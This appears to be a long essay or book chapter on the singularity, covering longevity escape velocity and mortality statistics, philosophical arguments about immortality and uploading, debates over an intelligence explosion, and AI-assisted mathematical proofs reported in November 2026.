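Singularity writers mostly promise agelessness. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that we will be able to live as long as we want, which he distinguished from living forever. He repeated the point in 2024, according to *Κορυφαίος μελλοντολόγος προβλέπει* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, with the example of a ten-year-old who can expect decades of life but could die tomorrow. He also believes in survival by copying. More and Kurzweil both treat ageing as something to overcome, and More mentions copying as part of the happier versions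 of a machine-led singularity. Neither promises a life without end, which is the main subject of the best-known philosophical argument against immortality.

### The arithmetic of not ageing

An adult's risk of dying within a year doubles roughly every eight years. A healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country has a risk of about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, it reaches 1 in 1,000 at 38, 1 in 125 at 62 and about 1 in 8 at 94. Half of a group of thirty-year-olds would be dead by 85.

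Now suppose that the risk stayed at 1 in 2,000. The chance of surviving n more years would be

(1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

which falls to one half when n is about 1,386. The mean remaining life would be 2,000 years, higher than the median because a few people would survive for a very long time. About 61% would live another thousand years, and fewer than 1% another ten thousand. Someone who had already lived for 5,000 years would have the same prospects as a thirty-year-old.

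The doubling also explains why curing particular diseases adds so little to lifespan. If medicine halved the risk of death at every age, a 68-year-old woman would have the risk that a 60-year-old woman has today, so people would live about eight years longer. Without ageing, halving the risk would add 2,000 years.

A person who did not age could still die in a fire, a war or a building collapse. Any constant risk of death, however small, kills everyone eventually, so she would have a real chance of living forever only if her yearly risk kept shrinking towards zero.

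### Longevity escape velocity

People alive today might avoid death from ageing without a complete cure if treatments improved fast enough to offset bodily decline. *Longevity escape velocity* is the condition in which medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) expressed the idea in terms of death rates. If a person's risk of death doubles every eight years, it rises by about 9% with each year of age. An 8.3% fall in death rates at every age during that year would cancel the rise. De Grey put the required fall at about 10% because he assumed that risk rises slightly faster with age.

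The table shows what different rates of progress would do for a thirty-year-old whose risk is now 1 in 2,000, if the progress never stopped.

| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Median remaining life |
|---|---|
| None | 55 years |
| 1.4% | 64 years |
| 4% | 91 years |
| 7% | 215 years |
| 8% | 524 years |
| 8.3% | 1,386 years |
| 9% | No limit: about 94% would never die |

The last row is unrealistic, since accidents would eventually stop the risk from falling. But the table shows how abrupt the transition is. Raising progress from zero to 7% a year adds 160 years to the median, while raising it from 7% to 8.3% adds almost 1,200. For the same reason, de Grey expected the first person to reach 1,000 to be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150, who would just miss the treatments that saved the younger person.

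De Grey proposed to end ageing by repairing seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage that build up with age. Early treatments that extended healthy life by 30% would give people about twenty more years, in which researchers could develop the next treatments, and so on. Each generation of treatments would have to arrive before the years gained from the previous one ran out. If the first worked but the second took sixty years, people would gain only a longer healthy life.

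*Life tables* would show whether a country had reached escape velocity. A life table lists how many years people of each age have left if death rates stay as they are. *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, gives figures from the US Social Security Administration. A man of 60 has 21.79 years left and a man of 61 has 21.04. A man therefore loses three-quarters of a year by living through the year, rather than a whole year, because he has survived the risk of dying at 60. For him to lose nothing, the next year's table would have to show at least 21.79 years at 61, or at least 22.04 to meet the stricter definition of a full year added.

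One such year would prove little. American life expectancy at birth rose by about 1.1 years in 2022, but only because fewer people were dying of Covid-19. A convincing result would need death rates among people over 60 to fall by 8% or more every year for perhaps a decade, without a disaster having raised them beforehand. If few people were taking a treatment, it could also work well long before it affected these tables.

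### How fast death rates are falling

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) examines death rates in 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people. In the 2010s, the probability of dying between the ages of 75 and 84 fell by 1.4% a year. Between 55 and 74, it fell by 1.2% a year for men and 0.7% for women. These rates are between a sixth and a twelfth of what escape velocity requires.

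Kurzweil puts current progress much higher. 24 Канал reports his claim that research already gives people back about four months for every year they live. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* found that women's life expectancy at birth rose at about the same rate worldwide, from 51.2 years in 1950 to 76.3 in 2023. But that figure includes countries where far fewer children now die, which doesn't extend the life of someone who is already 60. In the regions that Bonnet and colleagues studied, life expectancy at birth was rising by only 55 days a year for men and 35 for women just before the pandemic.

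The gains have also been slowing. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes a 2024 study by the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues of eight of the longest-lived countries, together with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Gains slowed almost everywhere except in South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, which had the longest-lived population, the researchers expected only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. They also calculated that if life expectancy kept rising by about three years a decade, as it did for most of the twentieth century, about one in five Japanese women would live past 120 and 6% would reach 150, a result Olshansky hoped readers would find ridiculous.

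Bonnet and colleagues replied that progress has not slowed everywhere. In the leading tenth of their regions, men still gained about two and a half months of life expectancy a year and women one and a half, only slightly less than in the 1990s. This is good evidence against a fixed limit that the longest-lived populations have already reached. But the leading regions changed over time, and those that led in the 1990s did slow down. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd to first for men between 2005 and 2019, and healthy, well-paid people moving in may account for some of that rise.

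Another way to check is to follow people born in the same year. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) applied six forecasting methods to 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the forecasts gave gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no generation reached an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown came from smaller improvements in survival before the age of five, when deaths are already so rare that there are few left to prevent.

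This last finding limits what we can infer about agelessness from the slowdown. Twentieth-century medicine mostly saved the young, and its gains had to shrink once nearly all children survived. A treatment that stopped ageing would reduce deaths among the old, which could still fall a long way. Olshansky has called escape velocity "voodoo demography", as 24 Канал reports, but he and his colleagues made an exception for technologies that slow ageing itself. He and Kurzweil therefore disagree mainly about whether such technologies are coming. We can conclude from the death rates that existing medicine isn't taking us to escape velocity, but not that a new kind of medicine won't.

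### Treatments aimed at ageing

Such treatments have worked in animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that silencing one gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. These results may not carry over to people, because long-lived species may benefit less. De Grey himself argued in 2004 that drugs that mimic the effects of a restricted diet, which lengthens life in many animals, would extend human life by a smaller percentage than mouse life. He put more hope in repairing damage, and thought that with enough money researchers could probably triple the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years. Nobody had done this by 2014, but the research had not received the $100 million a year he suggested.

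Human trials are much less advanced. The PEARL trial, published in 2025, tested rapamycin, a drug that extends life in mice. Just over a hundred healthy older adults took low weekly doses or a placebo for about a year. The drug made no significant difference to the trial's main measure, fat around the organs, though women on the higher dose gained some lean mass. The trial was too small and too short to show whether anyone would live longer.

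A more ambitious approach is *partial reprogramming*, which switches on some of the genes that can return an adult cell to an embryonic state, to try to make the cell younger without erasing its identity. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* reports that Life Biosciences, a company in Boston, planned the first human trial for 2026. A virus would carry three such genes into the eyes of people with damaged optic nerves. Restoring their sight would be important evidence that reprogramming works in people, but only in one tissue. Most other work is equally early, as Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* notes, and much of it targets particular diseases of old age.

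Kurzweil's predicted dates have moved later. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology could give him the body of a forty-year-old, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) observes doesn't seem to have worked out. In interviews in March 2024 he gave 2029 as the date for escape velocity. A heading in his book of that year, quoted in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025), promised that "diligent people" would reach it by around 2030. By 2026 he was saying 2032, so the predicted wait had grown from five years to six.

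He bases the forecast on AI that he expects to generate and test millions of possible treatments, with trials on simulated humans by 2030. His favourite precedent is a Covid-19 vaccine that took two days to design and ten months to develop. The example supports his critics as much as him, because nearly all of those ten months came after the design. Testing a treatment for ageing would take much longer, because its main benefit, fewer deaths, would appear only decades later. A simulation might shorten the wait, but researchers would first need evidence that it correctly predicts how treated people age, and nobody has yet aged under such a treatment.

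### Boredom or a stranger

A life without ageing may not be worth having, even if it is possible. The philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known case against endless life in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), named after a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, has taken an elixir that has kept her at 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose and dies.

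Williams thought her boredom was no accident. In his view, people keep going because of *categorical desires*, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. These desires give a person a reason to stay alive, whereas a desire for a comfortable bed matters only if the person is going to be alive anyway. He then posed a dilemma about endless life.

1. If a person's character stays fixed, she will eventually do everything that could matter to someone with that character, and her categorical desires will run out.
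2. If her character keeps changing, she may never be bored, but the person she becomes may have nothing to do with what she hoped for when she wanted to survive.

So endless life would be either tedious or of no interest to the person who now wants it.

John Martin Fischer replied to the first half in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He distinguished pleasures that exhaust themselves, like climbing a mountain to prove that one can, from repeatable pleasures like music, sex, good food and prayer. People can keep enjoying repeatable pleasures if they space them out and mix them with other things. Plenty of people want to live partly to hear more music and see their friends again. A defender of Williams might reply that repeatable pleasures are not categorical desires and that nobody stays alive for them, but this underrates them. Memory also fades, so a person might return to a novel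 after four hundred years and find it almost new.

The second half of the dilemma is harder to answer. Vinge remarked that a mind that never grew would come to resemble a tape loop, which suggests that a very long life would need change. But people already change a great deal. A girl of ten may be glad that she will live to 60, although most of what she will care about then means nothing to her yet. Her later life matters to her because each stage will grow out of the one before, for reasons she would accept at the time. The same could be true of someone who lives for 2,000 years. Williams may be right that she has little reason today to care about her last century, but each year she could still have good reason to want another ten years.

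His argument is also weaker against agelessness than against deathlessness. An ageless person who became as bored as Elina Makropulos could choose to die, as she did. The dilemma would then show that people might eventually make that choice, but not that they should want to die at 85.

Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that what we value depends on our having limited time, an objection to endless life that doesn't rest on boredom. We have to choose between careers, people and causes because we can't have them all, and ideas like danger, loss, recovery and security make sense only for beings who can die. We also understand a life as a series of stages, each with its own tasks. Beings who could never die would lack all this, so we couldn't say that their lives went better than ours by our standards.

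This is persuasive for deathlessness but much less so for agelessness. An ageless person could still lose her friends, miss a chance that never came again or die in a fire. Danger might even matter more to her. A one-in-a-million risk of death shortens life by an average of 26 minutes for someone with fifty years left, and by seventeen and a half hours for someone with 2,000 years left. De Grey expected people who hoped to live long enough for the treatments to start avoiding dangerous but vital jobs, which could harm the economy before any treatment existed. Of the things Scheffler lists, agelessness would mainly disrupt the stages of life.

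*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* argues that people can't know whether ageless life would be better or worse than ours, and that dedicating ourselves to achieving it is therefore irrational. This resembles Paul's problem of the vampire, but choosing not to age would be much easier to reverse than becoming a vampire. A woman of 80 who is offered ten more healthy years knows roughly what healthy years are like. She can decide again at 90, so she never has to judge a thousand years at once.

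### Whether an upload is the same person

Copying a person's mind would remove much of her remaining risk of death, but only if she would survive as a copy. Suppose she has two copies in different cities, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being destroyed in a given year, and engineers replace a lost copy at the end of the year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both copies in the same year is 1 in 4 million. A war might destroy both at once, so the real risk would be higher.

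In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. He discussed three methods of uploading. In *destructive uploading*, technicians might freeze a brain, slice it, record its structure and run a model of it on a computer. In *gradual uploading*, tiny devices replace neurons one at a time. *Nondestructive uploading* copies the brain and leaves it intact.

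On consciousness, Chalmers imagined gradually replacing a person's neurons with parts that do exactly what the old ones did. This assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. The person would go on behaving normally and saying that she was conscious. Her consciousness might vanish at one step, fade gradually or remain. It's hard to believe that replacing one neuron could extinguish it, or that it could fade until she saw only in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers concluded that it would most likely remain. People who think that consciousness requires living tissue would reject this, and he granted that nobody knows how either brains or computers could produce consciousness.

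A conscious upload might still not be the person who was copied. Chalmers imagines that yesterday a machine copied Dave's brain without harming it. Today there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave while the old brain exists, it's hard to see how destroying that brain could make him Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and replace him with a digital twin.

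The opposing argument, that a person would survive uploading, begins with a gradual case. If surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with digital parts each month, he surely survives the first month, and no later month seems different. After 100 months he is entirely digital and apparently still Dave. If the surgeons did the same thing over a few hours, or a few seconds, it would be hard to say at what speed he would stop surviving. So he should survive instant uploading too.

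This argument has the same form as the one about grains and heaps, and many small steps can add up to a large difference. Chalmers knew this and suggested that survival might come in degrees. But he had a better reason for optimism about gradual uploading, which is that Dave could stay awake throughout, with an unbroken stream of consciousness. Instant uploading lacks this reassurance. Chalmers was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading but said he would hesitate before the destructive kind. Philosophers disagree about a similar case. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% leaned towards saying that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed her body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31% leaned towards saying that she would die.

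Kurzweil is more confident. Sarosiek quotes him comparing a mind to a JPEG picture, which looks the same on a floppy disk as on a USB stick. The comparison supports the claim that an upload could have the same memories and personality. It doesn't help with the question about Dave, because two files with the same contents are still two files. We don't mind losing one copy of a picture if we have another, but a person facing destructive uploading wants to know whether she will still be there afterwards.

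Enhancement raises the same problem without any copying. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that after enough radical changes to a brain, "the person who remains may not even be you." On her view, people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. This is close to the second half of Williams's dilemma, except that the change might take a year instead of a thousand. A slower change would give each new trait time to grow out of the person's existing aims, which would make the change easier to see as that person's own development. But if what matters is how much of the original person remains at the end, a slower change would only delay the loss.

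### Whether agelessness is a change in kind

A longer healthy life is by itself a change of degree, at least until it goes far enough beyond the human range to count as a posthuman capacity. Agelessness is more plausibly a change in kind, though not by every criterion.

Halting the rise in each person's risk of death passes the threshold test unusually clearly. If death rates at each age fall by 7% a year, everyone's risk still rises as they get older. If the rates fall by 8.3% a year, each person's risk stays constant, so her expected remaining life no longer shortens with each birthday. That is new, and someone told only that medicine would improve a little faster wouldn't expect it. But an individual wouldn't notice the day it happened.

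Agelessness also meets Bostrom's criterion of capacity, through healthspan alone. It doesn't meet the criterion of organisation, because ageless people need not become parts of anything larger. Whether it meets the criterion of experience depends on how long a person lives. A sixty-year-old with a thirty-year-old's body would be in a familiar state, but nobody knows what it is like to remember eight centuries.

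Agelessness would partly meet the concepts criterion. People would have no use for the idea of dying of old age, and every death would be premature. De Grey expected retirement benefits to disappear because there would be no frail people to receive them. Parents and children might look the same age for centuries, and children could no longer count on inheriting a house or a throne. But courage, honesty and friendship would still apply, so people would keep many of the standards by which they judge a life, whereas the Crow lost far more of theirs. Agelessness would therefore change the course of a human life in kind, but not necessarily everything people live for.

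Who had access to it would also matter. Tuberculosis still kills more people in most years than any other infectious disease, as ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports, although doctors have known for decades how to treat it. In 2023, women's life expectancy was 83.7 years in high-income countries and 66.1 in sub-Saharan Africa. If only the rich stopped ageing, most people would live as they do now, alongside a minority who did not grow old.

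Agelessness does not by definition require minds greater than ours. Max More thought very long life would probably come before superintelligence, and de Grey's plan for repairing damage made no mention of AI. Kurzweil expects AI to do most of the work of ending ageing, but an AI could help to find a treatment without being superintelligent, and the people who took it would think just as they do now. Agelessness could therefore arrive without any other part of a singularity. Anissimov would then say there had been no singularity, but someone who defines a singularity as the end of ageing would say there had.

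Agelessness also does not have to arrive quickly. Escape velocity requires medicine to improve fast enough to keep people already alive from dying of ageing, so the pace of progress determines who survives to benefit. If researchers instead took three hundred years to develop a complete treatment, everyone now living would die before it was ready, but people born afterwards would be just as ageless.

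## Minds beyond the human range

The end of ageing and the appearance of minds far beyond ours could each happen without the other. Such minds might belong to enhanced humans or to machines. Vinge counted both as superhuman, but the difference matters greatly to the people concerned. A woman who enhanced her memory and reasoning far past the present human maximum would have a posthuman capacity, so by Bostrom's criterion her life would have changed in kind. If a machine acquired those abilities instead, her mind would stay the same.

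If a machine became superintelligent but worked only on abstract problems and never affected anyone, human life would go on as before. The world would still contain a new kind of mind, which is all that Sandberg's meaning D requires. How superhuman machines would change human life depends partly on how they surpass us.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms:

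- *Speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation in many general fields.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.

A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than ours could fit more than a year of thought into an hour. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, but to this mind the fall would seem to last over an hour.

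Faster thinking is an advantage only if the thinker's surroundings don't speed up as well. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter considered what would happen if both accelerated together. In a simulated city that ran a thousand times faster than ours, with its own simulated sun, clocks and trains would keep pace with the inhabitants' thoughts. A day there would feel like a day, and nobody inside could notice the acceleration. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), granted that a perfectly uniform speed-up might be undetectable, but he expected real ones to be uneven. If someone in the fast city telephoned our world, a reply that took us a minute would take almost 17 hours by her clock.

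Collective superintelligence works best on problems that people can divide up. Thousands of engineers can design an airliner that none of them could design alone. But in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on every move, though he said he had never put so much effort into a game.

Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence starts with people who lack one particular ability. Someone of normal intelligence may be unable to recognise faces, for example, and have to identify people by their voice or coat. So ordinary thinking depends on specialised talents as well as general intelligence. There may be other talents that no human has, and we would not notice their absence, just as a species without face recognition would not notice that it lacked that ability.

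### From AI to AI++

When philosophers discuss whether such minds will appear, they usually focus on an argument Chalmers set out in 2010. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
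2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

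For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The second premise depends on building AI by an *extendible* method, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer, whereas having children is not, because getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent.

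The third premise is Good's old argument, which rests on an assumption Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the 49th will be about 107 times (1.1⁴⁹) as capable as the starting point.

If the thesis fails, the outcome depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines will never be more than about 21% better than they were at the start. If the improvements are instead 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, each equal to 10% divided by the generation number, progress has no upper limit, but a hundredfold gain would take about 60 billion billion generations.

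A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion. Since teachers also teach teachers, a "superteacher" who surpassed all existing teachers could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because pupils' brains have limits. The argument about AI has the same form, so it needs evidence that designing AI is different from teaching.

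### Undefined terms and diminishing returns

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and attacked it in an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and had left it to others to prove him wrong. He added that the clause about defeaters reduced the argument to saying that something is true unless something proves it false.

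Chalmers's paper answers the last complaint better than the talk apparently did. Defeaters only prevent machines from using an ability they have. If AI+ systems tried hard to build better successors, with plenty of money and electricity, and failed, the failure would not be due to a defeater, and the third premise would be false. Chalmers admits that the boundary is blurred in some cases, since a shortage of resources may either prevent someone from using an ability or mean that she never had it.

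The paper also contains the missing definitions, but they assume that a mouse, a person and a machine can all be placed on a single scale. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument without the word "intelligence". It requires an ability G, such that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more still, and another ability H that we care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be skill at programming and H skill at science. This version is less vague but supports a narrower conclusion, because we can no longer assume that everything improves together. Chalmers thought the link to G was more plausible for science than for happiness or wisdom.

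Thorstad accepts the idea of general intelligence for the sake of argument but disputes the growth that a singularity would require. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and chips kept improving only because companies spent so much more on research. A more intelligent researcher would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

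There is good evidence that later improvements will be harder, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require them to be easy. Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of the next improvement, so growth accelerates if effort rises faster than difficulty. With human researchers, effort rises slowly, because training one takes more than twenty years. If machines do the research, each improvement makes them better at it, and their owners can copy them. Neither side has the numbers to show whether effort would then rise faster than difficulty.

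Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess programs. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so the programs' odds against a fixed opponent improved exponentially. Neither measure is obviously the right one for intelligence. Chalmers had acknowledged that the argument will succeed on some measures and fail on others, which helps Pigliucci's case more than Thorstad's.

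Chalmers defended proportionality by arguing that Alan Turing was only fairly slightly above an average person in intelligence, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the early days of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find, and that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably cleverer than he was but designed no computers. Thorstad is right, and the example can't support a claim about dozens of generations.

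Chalmers has a better reply, which doesn't depend on proportionality. Even if no machine ever thinks better than the cleverest human, machines could still be faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which would make it about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. He would place it at least as far above us as we are above dogs, though perhaps not as far as we are above mice.

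### Whether people can understand everything

The gap between this being and the scientists is unlike the gap between a human and a dog, because the scientists could do everything the being does if they had enough time, while a dog could never build a bomb. We can separate quality superintelligence from the other two forms by asking whether there are tasks that no number of humans could do in any amount of time.

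The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, who can understand anything that can be understood. He draws on a comparison with computers. A pocket calculator can do only certain sums, but a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Better hardware only makes it faster or gives it more memory. Deutsch thinks human minds, unlike those of dogs, are universal in a similar way. If he is right, a superhuman mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and we could add both to ourselves.

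This explains why there need not be a gap between us and greater minds like the one between dogs and people. But the universality of computers has been proved for precisely defined machines, and nobody has defined a universal explainer precisely enough to prove anything about one. Being able to carry out a computation also doesn't mean understanding it, since a clerk with a pencil and unlimited paper could follow any program step by step without knowing what it was for. Deutsch must also claim that people can break any explanation into pieces small enough for a human mind and then see how they fit together. This has worked very well so far, which is evidence for the claim, but we would be unlikely to know about explanations for which it failed.

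A mind is *cognitively closed* to something if it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. The philosopher Colin McGinn believes human minds are closed to at least one thing, the natural property of the brain that explains consciousness. Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, quotes him as saying that we are "cut off by our very cognitive constitution" from grasping it. McGinn's main argument is that introspection acquaints us only with experiences and looking at a brain acquaints us only with tissue, so neither can give us a concept of the property that links them. A critic can answer that physicists never perceived electrons either, and formed the concept by trying to explain what they did perceive. McGinn also points out that philosophers keep returning to the same unsatisfactory theories. This is weak evidence of closure, because people have often solved problems after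 centuries of failure. But human minds could be closed to something even if no human could prove it.

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, proposes a different kind of superhuman mind. He defines AI+ more strictly than Chalmers does, so making a human-level machine faster, larger or more numerous isn't enough. On his account, a creature that can tell appearance from reality can also wonder whether everything is an illusion. That leaves it with a self that seems cut off from the world, and with puzzles about consciousness and survival that no observation can settle. Shanahan thinks evolution built this hard division between subject and object into us because our ancestors had to protect themselves, and that a machine might lack it. He imagines machines that regularly split and merge, pass on their memories each time, and stay stable long enough in between to think. "There is thought" would suit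 them better than "I think", and they would not worry about whether a person survives uploading.

This is the most detailed description anyone has given of a mind that differs from ours in more than power. Chalmers noticed that these superior beings share the Buddhist and Wittgensteinian views Shanahan already favoured, and joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly be dualists, as Chalmers is. A more serious difficulty is that, as Shanahan allows, a few people may reach this condition after decades of mental training, and a machine of merely human intelligence could too. So his machines may have a different attitude to certain questions without being able to do anything that is impossible for us. He also suggests that they might not want to create successors, in which case something like enlightenment would be the defeater that stops AI+ from leading to AI++.

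### The proofs of November 2026

A team with unlimited time could find any proof of a given length, because there are only finitely many texts of that length to write out and check. If we ask only which tasks people could complete, then no theorem with a written proof is beyond us. It is more useful to ask whether there are results that people could never understand, however long they studied them, and mathematics now provides some real cases.

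On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics for 167 years. The hypothesis concerns how closely a smooth formula approximates the number of primes below x. If it is true, the error is never much larger than the square root of x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula is off by about 130.

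According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge released his proof not as an ordinary paper but as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day. A person checking one line a minute for eight hours a day would need 97 years. A thousand people could finish in about five weeks without knowing what the proof was about. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* points out, for most of history people convinced others that a theorem was true by explaining why. Lean makes it possible to establish that a theorem is true without that explanation. Alpöge admitted that he didn't fully understand the parts Claude had supplied.

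People can follow the idea behind the proof, at least in outline. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge as saying that the argument descends from one the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the problem. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. So if it has a zero repeated k times at every point of some set, the set has at most d/k points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude's earlier ideas led them to try a chain of constructions called theta lifts in place of repeated zeros, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

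The details were much harder to follow. Eight days after the proof's release, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) described it as almost unreadable. Some of the difficulty came from careless writing, since Alpöge had made no effort to keep the proof short. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November his colleagues, again with Claude, released a version of 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the central argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, though his 265-page account still had gaps. Other people produced expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages with a great deal of help from AI.

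So by the end of November people could follow the plan of the proof but not all of it. This is poor evidence of cognitive closure. Experts took about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which was under seventy pages long, and nobody concluded that it was beyond human understanding.

People might also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost twelve years and released an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages on the same day as Alpöge. According to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, found the draft credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it needs a lot of work. If the draft holds up, one person had almost proved the hypothesis by a different route.

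Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 13 rows, each is a sum of more than six billion products. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for calculating the determinant. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's paper is only 70 pages long and that no human mathematician had checked it when it came out. A computer checked the proof before people understood it, but the paper is short enough for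 them to read.

Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. With the best possible method the work grows as n^2.25, so doubling n multiplies it by about 4.8. This theorem and VP ≠ VNP apply to every mind that works by ordinary arithmetic, so even a superintelligence could not get around them. This slightly supports Deutsch's view that some limits are the same for everyone.

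These results show that AI can do in months mathematics that people expected to take decades. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The speed is superhuman, and perhaps the breadth is too, since the proof combines fields that few people know equally well, but this isn't yet evidence of superhuman quality. Better evidence would be a theorem that anyone could state, but whose computer-checked proof nobody could explain even after decades of study with patient AI tutors.

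### Beyond mathematics and programming

Bostrom defines superintelligence as covering virtually all domains, so theorems alone can't establish that it has arrived. People disagree about how far the skill behind these proofs extends. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Understanding AI considers the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that machines could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both views may be right, since there is no definite test for how well a wedding is planned.

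Whether AI+ exists has no single answer under Chalmers's first definitions. Current AI systems are better than nearly everyone at proving theorems, but people were still involved in most code changes at Google DeepMind in October 2026. Chalmers's version with G and H fits such uneven abilities better, and Pigliucci's doubts about a single scale of intelligence have turned out to be reasonable. But unevenness is no reason to expect progress to stop, because engineers can work on the weaknesses too.

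### Implants, drugs and borrowed intelligence

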